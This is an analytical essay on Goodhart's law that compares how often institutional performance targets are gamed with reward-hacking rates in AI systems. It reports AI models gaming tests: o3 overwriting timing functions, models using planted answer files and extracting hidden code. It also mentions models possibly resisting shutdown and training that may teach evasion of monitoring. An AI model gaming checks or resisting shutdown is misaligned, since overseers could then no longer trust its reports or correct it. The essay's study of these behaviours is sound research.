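The range for some gaming somewhere in a programme is high mainly because the programmes are large. Even rare misreporting is almost certain to occur among hundreds of organisations, and gaming includes much more than misreporting. The lower limit is only 90 per cent because misreporting may be concentrated in some programmes and absent from others. The range does not apply to programmes as small as Scotland's 15 hospital trusts.

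The lower limit for the share of organisations that misreport is 5 per cent, from the English spot checks (2 in 41, excluding the disputed case). The upper limit is about half, which is roughly the share of Chinese cities with suspicious pollution readings. Inspectors found that a third of English ambulance trusts had altered response times, but if they missed one offender in three, the true share was also about half. The range excludes New York's schools, where the share was nearly 100 per cent, because teachers there were mostly helping their own students to pass. The range covers misreporting of any size. The share of organisations whose false figures account for most of their reported gain must be lower, but nobody has counted it.

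The evidence is weakest for net harm. In the *Systematic review*, 39 studies reported the size of an effect on care. Three of them each found a negative effect on a single target, meaning that care improved less than it did without the payments, alongside positive effects on other targets. This is mildly reassuring, but only five of the 39 also measured care that the scheme did not reward, where much of the harm would be. If only those five count as tests and none found net harm, the rate of net harm is between 0 and 87 per cent.

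A better test compares results on the underlying goal with what would have happened without the target. At least six of the programmes or trials described so far come close to this test: the four-hour target, the QOF, the payments to 266 American hospitals, the trials of payments for blood pressure and cholesterol, and the job-placement contracts. None showed net harm. If they were a random sample, the true rate could be as high as 39 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, which gives the upper limit of 40. But the sample is not random, and some of the studies could have missed a moderate harm. The London scheme that paid for higher thresholds is a possible seventh case, since patients' average blood pressure ended slightly above its earlier trend. Counting it as net harm would raise the upper limit to 52 per cent.

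The table has no range for programmes in which gaming cancelled most of the reported gain. The immunisation scheme came close to that threshold, and the London blood pressure indicator probably exceeded it. Few other programmes have an independent measure of their gain, and researchers chose to study several of those that do because they already suspected a problem. Any range calculated from these programmes would be almost as wide as 0 to 100 per cent.

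## Whether a rate from institutions carries over to AI systems

All the ranges so far describe hospitals, schools, cities and other human institutions. Applying them to AI requires the transfer premise, the claim that a failure rate found in institutions holds roughly for AI systems. If "roughly" means within a factor of two, and 20 per cent of some class of public targets failed, we would expect between 10 and 40 per cent of comparable AI systems to fail.

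A rate from institutions might carry over to AI systems because both are often judged by a proxy, as when a ministry judges a hospital by its waiting times. Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it. The reward is usually a proxy for what people want from the system. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains that the reward for coding systems often depends on whether the finished program passes a hidden set of tests, which covers only part of what a user wants from software.

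AI systems and institutions also game targets in some similar ways. Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system exploits a flaw in how it is scored. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* describes a timed test in which o3 overwrote the computer's timing functions, so its program appeared to run much faster than it did. English ambulance staff who "corrected" their response times did something similar.

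This shows that the same kind of failure can happen in both institutions and AI systems, but not that it happens equally often. The two differ in several ways that should affect the rate.

### What would raise or lower the rate

Training an AI system involves a much stronger search than a manager can carry out. A manager under pressure might think of a handful of ways to reach a target, whereas training can try an enormous number and will keep any that score well, including ones no person would have thought of. *SpecBench* (2026) reports that the gap between the proxy score and the real score widened as AI agents (systems that work through a task in many steps, using software tools) got more steps. Stronger search should therefore push the failure rate up. But it also finds more of the honest solutions, and the difficulty of reaching those seems to matter a great deal. Thaman (2026), in *Reward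 Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models harder versions of the same tasks, with the same loopholes but more work needed to solve them honestly, and the rate of hacking rose in all 13.

AI systems also make far more attempts. If a model hacks in 0.8 per cent of runs, the chance of at least one hack in 300 independent runs is about 91 per cent, by the formula used earlier for hospital trusts. The extra attempts change the rate only if the whole series of runs counts as one unit. During training, however, they can also raise the rate per run, because a hack that earns a reward becomes more likely in later runs.

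Professional norms stop some people from gaming targets. In New Zealand, for example, a few clinicians refused to falsify waiting times. An AI system belongs to no profession, so we might expect more hacking, but training can partly substitute for professional norms. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and concluded that the details of training matter. A written rule is a weaker substitute. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) found that adding a warning against invalid shortcuts to the instructions reduced the rate of hacking only from 60 to 54 per cent. Norms can also work against honest figures, as when New York's teachers raised exam scores largely out of kindness to their students.

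Managers may game a target because they fear losing their jobs if they miss it, but the fear of getting caught can also deter them. An AI system has no job to lose, so these pressures are absent in their human form, and it is hard to guess whether that makes gaming more or less likely overall. During training, developers can penalise only the hacking they detect. Mantas Mazeika of the non-profit Center for AI Safety warns in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that this may inadvertently train models to evade monitoring.

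Developers can change a reward quickly, which is the clearest reason to expect a lower rate. The British scheme for general practices ran for ten years before dropping many of its indicators, but a developer who notices a loophole can often close it by editing code. Thaman did this by restricting which files the agents could read, checking intermediate steps and protecting the scoring software. The hacking rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, while the share of tasks completed hardly changed. The same flexibility is a danger if the system can reach the scoring code, as o3 could.

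Strong search and repeated attempts probably raise the failure rate for AI systems, while easily corrected rewards probably lower it. The absence of norms and fear could raise or lower it. Nobody has measured these effects on a common scale, so we can't say whether an institutional rate is too high or too low for AI.

### Why the strength of search matters

There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that the institutional rate carries over to AI systems. A stronger search is more likely to find the rare cases where the proxy and the goal differ greatly, so two proxies that perform equally well under a weak search can perform very differently under a strong one.

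Suppose we want to choose the best of many options whose true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a spread of 1. One proxy adds an error to each option's true value, drawn from the same bell curve. These errors have a thin tail, meaning that very large ones almost never occur. The other proxy is exact, except that 1 option in 1,000 contains a loophole that adds 10 points to its score. This is a crude version of a heavy tail, in which very large errors are rare but not negligible. The table gives the expected true value of the option with the highest proxy score.

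| Options compared | Noisy proxy | Proxy with rare loopholes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

The second proxy is much better by the usual standard, correlation with the goal, at 0.95 compared with 0.71 for the noisy proxy. It also gives better results when there are 10 or 100 options. With 1,000 options, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one contains a loophole, and that option will then be chosen regardless of its true value. Someone who had watched institutions choose among 10 options would have recommended the wrong proxy for a system that chooses among 1,000.

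El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse the general case by examining the options with the very highest scores. If the goal and the gap both follow bell curves, the correlation between proxy and goal among these options shrinks towards zero extremely slowly. If the goal has an upper limit and the gap follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed pattern, the goal first improves as selection gets stricter, then falls sharply until it is no better than if the options had been chosen at random. As a rough guide for such cases, they calculate that a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 is safe only for choosing the top 14 per cent of options or more. Choosing the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

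They also simulate a recommendation system whose designers underestimate how far past recommendations shape a user's tastes. Across 100,000 randomly drawn settings, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest proxy score reached only 986 on the goal, while another setting reached 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not regard this simple model as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows how choosing the setting with the highest proxy score can give a very poor result even when the proxy and the goal are strongly correlated.

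The effect of selection can depend on how the gap is related to the goal, as well as on the tail. Majka and El-Mhamdi call Goodhart's law "benign" when the correlation fades but the goal keeps improving. They show that this happens when the gap and the goal follow bell curves, even if the two are related, provided that the goal varies more than the gap. In their heavy-tailed example, the largest gaps tend to occur where the goal is worst, and stricter selection drives the goal towards its minimum. A somewhat lighter tail makes the goal fall faster. Doubling the required score eventually divides the expected goal by 4 with one shape of tail and by 16 with a lighter one.

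None of this shows that AI systems fail more often than institutions. If the gaps between AI rewards and the intended goals have thin tails, a stronger search may do no damage. But Majka and El-Mhamdi say researchers still need to find out how common heavy tails are in practice. Until then, we can infer little about the failure rate under strong search from the rate observed in institutions, where search is weak.

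### A drop in 19.3 per cent of simulations

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured a frequency directly, in simulations small enough for them to know the true goal exactly. Their environments included grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, branching trees and randomly generated worlds with up to 512 possible situations. In each, they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true goal and blended the two in different proportions to make proxies that were closer to or further from that goal. They then optimised each proxy harder and harder and recorded the true reward.

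In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. Karwowski and colleagues explain this geometrically. At first, the program moves straight in the direction of the proxy, which also improves the goal if the two are reasonably similar. Eventually it can go no further in that direction and has to turn, and each turn may take it away from the goal. Drops are therefore more likely when the proxy is further from the goal or the optimisation is stronger.

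The 19.3 per cent figure depends on the mixture of environments and proxies that Karwowski and colleagues chose, so it should not be read as the failure rate of AI systems. Developers do not choose rewards at random, and real tasks are much larger than a 14-by-14 grid. The figure also includes drops of any size, even if the program still ends up far better than it started. Under the coding rule used here, such a case is not net harm, and it is not necessarily a cancelled gain.

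A developer who can put a limit on how much the proxy differs from the goal can calculate when to stop optimising, which institutions can rarely do. In the simulations, stopping at that point prevented every drop, but it also lost an average of between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment.

### Rates of reward hacking in current systems

The most relevant evidence comes from tests of AI systems that people use. AISI set five models cybersecurity tasks with clear rules and searched the records for forbidden actions and workarounds. Thaman gave agents jobs such as analysing logs and speeding up programs, and counted a run as hacking if the agent took a shortcut around the task or tampered with the scoring. Prasad and colleagues planted shortcuts in data that agents were supposed to use to make predictions. 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ* describes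 CheatBench, in which the Center for AI Safety hid a file with the answer in every task without expressly forbidding its use. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives some of the newest figures, which come from Gray Swan, an AI security company.

| Test | Systems tested | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity tasks (AISI, in The Decoder) | 5 models | 7.8% | 14.1% |
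| Multi-step computer work (Thaman) | 13 models | 0% | 13.9% |
| Data with planted shortcuts (Prasad and colleagues) | 7 agents | 20.8% | 76.1% |
| Planted answer files (CheatBench, in IT Brew) | Major current models | 11% | 78% |
| 25 scenarios (Gray Swan, in Fakti.bg) | Major current models | 0.8% | 62.8% |

These rates span almost the whole range from 0 to 100 per cent, and much of the variation comes from differences between the tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 hacked in 4.1 per cent of cases on Gray Swan's test and 11 per cent on CheatBench. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that o3 hacked in 1 to 2 per cent of test cases in 2025, but Thaman found that it hacked in 11.8 per cent of cases on standard tasks and 19.6 per cent on hard ones.

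The kind of task can matter even more. On CheatBench, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 5 per cent of game tasks but in every task that asked for reports and factual answers. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) found no hacking by any agent on problems from a mathematics competition, while its detector flagged most runs on a test of whether models call software functions correctly. In *BAITBENCH*, 82.5 per cent of runs were hacks when agents could look up an answer by matching records, but only 16.3 per cent were when the data contained nothing to learn. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) concludes from 21 text games that a model's tendency to hack in one setting does not predict its behaviour in another. If the hacking rate on one AI test is a poor predictor of the rate on another, the failure rate of hospital targets is unlikely to be a better predictor.

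A model's rate can also depend on which runs are counted. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate in *BAITBENCH*, 20.8 per cent, but more than half of its runs recorded no experiments. Among the runs that recorded any, the rate was 46.8 per cent.

Most of these tests probably overstate how often hacking occurs in ordinary use, because their designers wanted to provoke it. Gui, for example, selected 20 hard programming tasks, removed the later versions of the code that contained the answers, and blocked internet access. At least one of eight models still searched for the answer on 18 of the 20 tasks, although Claude Opus 4.8 almost never did. The resulting 90 per cent is the share of tasks, rather than runs, and it includes attempts that could not have succeeded. But detectors miss some hacks, and AISI and Thaman describe their figures as lower bounds.

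Nearly all the rates also use the weakest grade of failure, that some gaming occurs, and none of the tests measures net harm. Prasad and colleagues come closest to testing whether gaming cancelled the gain, because they scored every solution again on hidden data without the shortcut. In the two numerical prediction tasks, every run that AI judges classified as hacking did worse on the hidden data, usually by a wide margin. But the judges had access to those scores, so the lower scores don't independently confirm the classifications.

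It is also unclear how to score the hacks. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task ruled out. For example, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR scored cheating as failure, 71 hours (with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400) when it discarded the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours when it scored cheating as success. METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It reports that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way, but gives no rate.

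The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that results on reward hacking "should not be pooled into one rate", much as reviewers of pay for performance declined to pool their studies. It asks researchers to report the unit of analysis, the number of independent runs, the rule for what counts as an exploit, how much opportunity the system had to inspect the tests, and whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed. Without these details, the 0.8 per cent from one test and the 78 per cent from another can't be compared.

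### How quickly tests outweigh the analogy

Someone who knows nothing about an AI system except that its makers trained it on a proxy might still start from an institutional rate. The question is how long to hold on to it once test results arrive. A standard method is to treat the initial estimate as if it came from a certain number of earlier observations and add the new ones:

updated rate = (*r* × *w* + *f*) ÷ (*w* + *n*)

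Here *r* is the initial rate, *w* is the number of observations it is worth, *f* is the number of failures in the new tests and *n* is the number of tests. As an invented example, suppose the initial rate is 10 per cent and we treat it as worth 20 observations, or 2 failures in 20 cases. If the system then fails 30 of 100 tests, the updated rate is (2 + 30) ÷ (20 + 100), or 27 per cent. The initial rate, which comes from the analogy with institutions, has a sixth of the weight in this result. It would have had half the weight after 20 tests.

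Someone who trusts the analogy more could count the 10 per cent as 200 observations instead of 20, and the same tests would then raise it only to 17 per cent. But 200 is hard to justify, and 20 is already generous, because researchers have independently checked only about a dozen institutional programmes, and the differences between institutions and AI systems are a reason to discount even those.

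The calculation also assumes that the 100 tests are independent, but they may not be. Gray Swan's lowest rate was 0.8 per cent, and one scenario out of its 25 would be 4 per cent, so it must have run at least some scenarios several times. Repeated runs of the same scenario tend to give similar results. If the 100 invented tests were 10 scenarios run 10 times each, and every run of a scenario gave the same result, they would count as only 10 observations. The updated rate would then be (2 + 3) ÷ (20 + 10), or 17 per cent. Testing 100 different tasks would therefore be much more informative than running a few tasks repeatedly.

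For a new AI system that nobody has tested, results from similar systems on similar tasks are a better starting point than any rate from hospitals or schools, because they involve the same kind of system and training, and often the same kind of reward. Results from tests designed to provoke hacking may still not carry over fully to ordinary use, which may offer fewer loopholes or make honest work easier.

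## Which arguments about AI risk the rate supports

People who cite Goodhart's law in debates about AI are usually arguing about whether to expect trouble in general, rather than predicting how one system will do on one test. They make at least five versions of this argument, and the rate at which institutions' performance targets fail supports some versions more than others. Each version also needs a premise that a failure rate can't establish.

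### All targets fail, so AI will fail

The boldest argument has two premises:

1. Every measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.
2. Developers train AI systems to maximise a measure.

The rate does not support the claim that every AI system will fail the goal behind its measure. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), which proposes a global standard for approving high-risk AI, comes close to making that claim. It states as a general rule that once a benchmark decides whether a system complies, developers optimise the system "to pass the test rather than to be safe". Yet the proposed standard is itself a set of tests. A system would have to pass on several dimensions at once, with evidence behind each score, so that high accuracy could not make up for poor control. If the rule had no exceptions, developers would optimise for these tests too, so the proposal makes sense only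 if some targets hold up better than others.

The institutional record contradicts the claim that every target fails, if failure means serious failure. One counterexample is enough, and England's four-hour emergency target is probably one, since hospitals gamed it but on the best estimate it saved lives. If any gaming counts as failure, the claim is close to true for large programmes, but it then implies only that some gaming will occur somewhere, which hardly anyone would dispute.

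Defenders can reply with a mathematical result. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the world has several valuable features, resources are limited, and the proxy omits at least one feature. If an optimiser maximises the proxy, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible value. This is because, if an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the optimiser could score higher by moving resources from it to a feature the proxy includes.

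This is a strong result, but it does not prove harm. In Neth's example the features are happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*, and the true value of a situation is their sum. Neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them so that

2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20

The proxy counts only happiness, and maximising it leads to about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. The same proxy, optimised equally hard, therefore lowers the total from 6 to about 4.25 in a world that starts with 3 units of each, but raises it from 4 to about 4.25 in a world that starts with 2 units of each.

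Harm requires a further condition, which Neth calls Actual Balance. Some omitted feature must be above its minimum today, and it must matter so much that reducing it to that minimum would leave things worse than they are now, whatever else improved. Neth finds this plausible, and it surely often holds for goals like health or education, but somebody has to check it for each target. The theorem also describes only the end state of optimisation, so it doesn't show how soon the damage begins.

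A more cautious defence is that targets always face pressure towards failure, even if they do not always fail. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that this pressure arises whenever rewards or selection depend on the proxy and the system is complex enough to offer ways of raising the proxy that do not serve the goal. They add that the pressure "does not guarantee failure", and a measure under pressure may remain useful, according to the University of Bonn's summary of the article (2023).

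One of the four, Braganza, had already built a model in which the pressure has a limit. Despite its title, *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (2019) found that corruption settles at a stable level. That level depends on how much people want to do their jobs well and on how much information the proxy carries about the goal, which Braganza represents as the cosine of the angle between proxy and goal. At 60 degrees the cosine is 0.5, so work aimed purely at the proxy still does half as much good as work aimed at the goal. At 120 degrees the cosine is −0.5, and work aimed purely at the proxy does harm.

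The claim that all performance targets come under pressure is much easier to believe than the claim that they all fail. But it implies only that AI systems will be under pressure too, and leaves open how good their proxies are and what limits that pressure.

Another version of the argument is that an AI system might end up pursuing something other than what its training rewarded, even if the reward matched the goal perfectly. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses squirrels as an analogy. Natural selection favoured squirrels that passed on their genes, but the squirrels acquired a compulsion to hoard nuts without knowing its purpose. Institutional failure rates have no bearing on this worry, because they concern the gap between a measure and a goal. They also come from cases where people such as hospital managers already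 had desires before the target was introduced.

### Targets often fail, so this one probably will

The next, more modest argument is that targets often fail, the objective of a given AI system is relevantly similar to those targets, and so it will probably fail too. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), a paper on transparency in AI, argues along these lines that once people know a metric affects important decisions, it "will be gamed" and will therefore "likely" stop being a good metric. Thomas and Uminsky, in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI*, similarly write that the optimisation central to AI "often leads to manipulation, gaming" and a focus on the short term.

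Thomas and Uminsky rely on case studies, such as essay-marking software that gave high marks to sophisticated nonsense. These cases were chosen to illustrate a problem, so they cannot show how often it occurs. Some may not be examples of Goodhart's law. In their reply to commentaries, John and colleagues distinguish open failure, where a proxy was poor to begin with, from closed failure, where optimising the proxy made it worse. The essay software might have rewarded nonsense even if no student had tried to exploit it, which would make it an open failure.

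Open and closed failure can call for opposite remedies. One commentator, Szocik, describes quotas for women and minorities in positions of power as failed proxies for equality, partly because they do nothing for millions of women elsewhere. John and colleagues answer that this is open failure and, if anything, a reason to apply quotas more widely. In closed failure, relying more on the proxy would tend to make things worse. A failure rate that mixes the two gives little guidance about what to do.

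For "probably" to be right, the failure rate has to be above 50 per cent. The rough range for net harm in institutions was 0 to 40 per cent, which is too low even at the top. AI systems would have to fail more than 1.25 times as often as institutions if the true institutional rate were 40 per cent, and more than five times as often if it were 10 per cent. The argument therefore needs a reason to think AI systems fail that much more often, and the institutional record cannot supply one. It could still be right to say that gaming will probably cancel most of the gain from a target, since the evidence on that kind of failure is too thin to give a useful range.

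A defender might drop the word "probably" and say that a one-in-five chance of net harm is reason enough to test an objective before relying on it. That is sensible advice for most systems, but it no longer requires failure to be likely, only harmful enough to justify the effort of a test.

### Stronger optimisers will game more

Another argument treats human gaming as the least we should expect:

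1. People with limited time and skill already game targets.
2. AI systems search for high scores harder than people do.
3. A stronger optimiser games at least as much as a weaker one.

If all three are true, the rate in AI is at least as high as the institutional rate. Manheim and Garrabrant similarly say that the importance of these effects depends on the power behind the optimisation. Thomas and Uminsky call AI "particularly efficient (even too efficient!)" at optimising metrics. Neth thinks that the heavy optimisation pressure in training makes proxy failure more likely, and that the pressure will probably grow if developers keep using more computing power.

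The record clearly shows that people game targets, so the argument's weak point is its claim about stronger optimisers. A failure rate covers optimisers of whatever strength happened to be present, so it can't show what changes as they get stronger. To test the claim, researchers would have to compare stronger and weaker optimisers on the same target. Skill makes both cheating and honest success easier, and Britain's AI Security Institute found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheated.

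In a commentary on the 2023 article, Moldoveanu refines the claim, suggesting that proxies fail because the people under a target usually know more about the task than the regulator and spend more time thinking about it. On this view, failure depends on the difference in sophistication between the two sides. John and colleagues agree that this is worth exploring but reply that failure needs no sophistication. Newborn marsupials race to reach a teat, so natural selection has favoured strong front limbs. If they could all agree to halve the size of their front paws, the same ones would win and all would save energy. Athletes can make this kind of agreement, and their organisations ban doping, so sophistication can reduce proxy failure as well as increase it.

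If the difference in sophistication is what matters, AI could also help the regulator. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) says only that a target "can" stop being a good measure, and that the outcome depends on the resources verification requires. It argues that modern AI could fundamentally change that requirement. A stronger optimiser might have less success gaming a target against a much stronger checker than a weak optimiser has with no checker.

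Defenders can best answer by pointing to a kind of failure that doesn't require cheating. Manheim and Garrabrant describe an "extremal" effect, in which pushing a measure to extreme values takes the system into conditions where the measure's old relationship to the goal no longer holds. For example, an instrument for measuring wind speed may read too low in winds above its design limit, so its readings could predict damage well in ordinary weather but badly in a storm. A strong optimiser can reach such conditions without cheating, simply by doing very well on the measure.

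This is a good reason to expect measures to become less reliable as AI systems improve, but a measure can become less reliable without causing harm. Manheim and Garrabrant make this point with the example of a teacher who trains pupils in general exam technique. Scores on two different tests will then agree less closely, but the overall outcome is not necessarily worse. Using the institutional rate as a floor therefore requires separate evidence that failures of the grade in question become more common as capability increases.

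### Even a low rate matters

A fourth argument accepts that failure may be rare. It holds that a low rate is still serious if there are very many deployments, or if a single failure could be extremely costly. Neth makes the point about scale, noting that proxy failure in a system deployed across the planet matters much more than in a single person. The argument is easiest to assess as a multiplication:

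expected loss = number of deployments × failure rate × average loss per failure

An institutional rate can at most inform the middle term. With a million deployments, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent means 1,000 expected failures, and by the formula for at least one failure, it is practically certain that some will occur. The base rate therefore doesn't have to be high for the risk to be worth taking seriously. Whether it is alarming depends on how much harm the failures do, since a million spelling checkers could fail at that rate with little consequence.

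It also matters whether the failures happen together. Suppose 1,000 deployments each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, so we expect 10 failures a year on average. If the systems are all different and fail independently, there will be about 10 failures in most years. If they are copies of one system that fail under the same conditions, there will be no failures in about 99 years out of 100, and 1,000 in the other. People can usually cope with 10 failures a year, but might not cope with 1,000 at once.

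In another commentary, Kurth-Nelson and co-authors (2024) argue that a diverse and changing pool of agents makes proxy failure less harmful. In their reply, John and colleagues list the danger that a whole AI system or society might rely on a single global proxy and fail catastrophically. Hospitals under a national target share a proxy but have different managers, buildings and patients. Copies of an AI model may have much more in common, so even an institutional rate that matched the model's rate exactly could fail to show how the model's failures cluster.

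### Two records with the same failure rate

The version about a single costly failure rests on severity, which a frequency leaves out entirely. The following two records are invented.

| | Record A | Record B |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 100 | 100 |
| Serious failures | 10 | 10 |
| Failure rate | 10% | 10% |
| Loss in nine of the failures | £1 million each | £1 million each |
| Loss in the remaining failure | £1 million | £10 billion |
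| Average loss per target | £100,000 | About £100 million |

Both records have a failure rate of exactly 10 per cent, so more data on frequency would not help to tell them apart, although the average loss in record B is about 1,000 times larger. A study of losses could also mislead, because researchers who picked 50 of the targets in record B at random would have an even chance of missing the £10 billion failure and concluding that failures cost £1 million each.

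Neth measures severity by proxy loss. One form of it is the value of the present situation minus the value after somebody has maximised the proxy. In the example of happiness and beauty, the loss is 1.75 for the world that starts at 3 and 3, and −0.25 (a gain) for the world that starts at 2 and 2. Calculating proxy loss for a real target requires measuring the goal itself, and people generally use a proxy because they cannot do that.

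Severity also determines how low a failure rate has to be. Suppose a system brings a benefit *B* when it works and a loss *L* when it fails. If we care only about the average result, using the system is worthwhile when the failure rate is below

*B* ÷ (*B* + *L*)

If a failure does 9 times as much harm as a success does good, the highest acceptable failure rate is 10 per cent; at 999 times, it is 0.1 per cent. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a rate is below 0.1 per cent takes nearly 3,000 independent cases with no failures. The dozen or so institutional programmes with independent checks would be too few to show this even if all of them had succeeded.

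This makes the argument from cost the least vulnerable of the five to a low institutional rate. But it is easy to abuse, since anyone can oppose anything by imagining a large enough *L*. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry criticises researchers whose most general argument, as he describes it, is that we should apply the precautionary principle because serious experts share intuitions about possible catastrophe. He says he is open-minded about regulation to reduce unacceptable risks, so he need not deny that severity matters. The dispute is about whether the severe outcomes are credible. Shared intuitions are some evidence that they are, but an account of how a particular system could cause a particular disaster would be better evidence.

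Defenders can fairly reply that waiting for a record of disasters is a poor way to learn about them. AI could also do more harm than the worst case in the institutional record. At least 25 patients lost their sight because the eye clinic delayed follow-up appointments, but one clinic could harm only its own patients.

### Most targets do tolerably well

The sceptic argues from the same record that Goodhart's law gives little reason for alarm, because most targets do tolerably well, AI objectives are similar, and people notice and correct the failures before they do great harm. Parts of this argument appear in work by people who take such failures seriously. *Building less-flawed metrics* suggests that the well-publicised failures came partly from the success of metrics, which led people to apply them ever more widely. John and colleagues discuss many constraints that keep proxies useful,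 though they also warn of potentially catastrophic effects.

None of the six programmes or trials that came closest to testing for net harm showed any, which gives the sceptic some support. But those results are also compatible with a true failure rate near 40 per cent. The sceptic may well be right that most targets do not fail, but a large minority still could.

Whether a target has done "tolerably well" can also depend on whose goal we consider. Pernu (2024), in *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, argues that whether a proxy fails or succeeds depends on how much of the system we consider. For example, social media companies can increase viewing time by showing people threatening material, which counts as success for the company even if users would prefer not to see that material. A sceptic who counts successes therefore has to specify in advance whose goal they are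 using, as the coding rule requires.

The premise about correction is harder to defend. Failure rates from programmes like New York's exams, where outside markers ended the manipulation, come from settings where somebody could step in. They do not show what would have happened if nobody had noticed, or if the damage had been irreversible. John and colleagues suggest that correction is most reliable when the regulator is also under pressure. A company that rewards misleading indicators while losing money will eventually go bankrupt, but a public body under little pressure can keep a bad proxy for a long time.

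Ending a bad target can cause further damage. In 1902 French colonial officials in Hanoi paid residents for rat tails, and some residents began to breed rats. When the officials stopped paying, the breeders released their rats, and the city's rat population surged.

Neth considers the obvious way to correct an AI system, which is to let it maximise its proxy until things get worse, switch it off, and build a better proxy. This requires only a sense of whether things are improving, not a precise measure of the goal. But harm may be delayed, and an unrelated event can hide it or be mistaken for it. The system must also allow people to switch it off. Neth mentions some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, although it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He thinks this problem is probably more tractable than designing an ideal proxy.

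People can also make correction less necessary. *Building less-flawed metrics* recommends imagining how people might game a metric before introducing it, and then combining several metrics, choosing some at random or keeping them secret. Secrecy can undermine trust, though. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* acknowledges that publishing an AI system's metrics may make them easier to game, but says that outsiders cannot fully understand the system without them.

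A sceptic can answer that AI developers can usually correct mistakes faster than governments, and that frequent minor failures give them useful warnings. This reply is strong for a coding assistant whose mistakes show up in tests and are easy to undo. It is much weaker for a system whose first serious failure could be irreversible, because the developers might be unable to correct that failure however fast they work.
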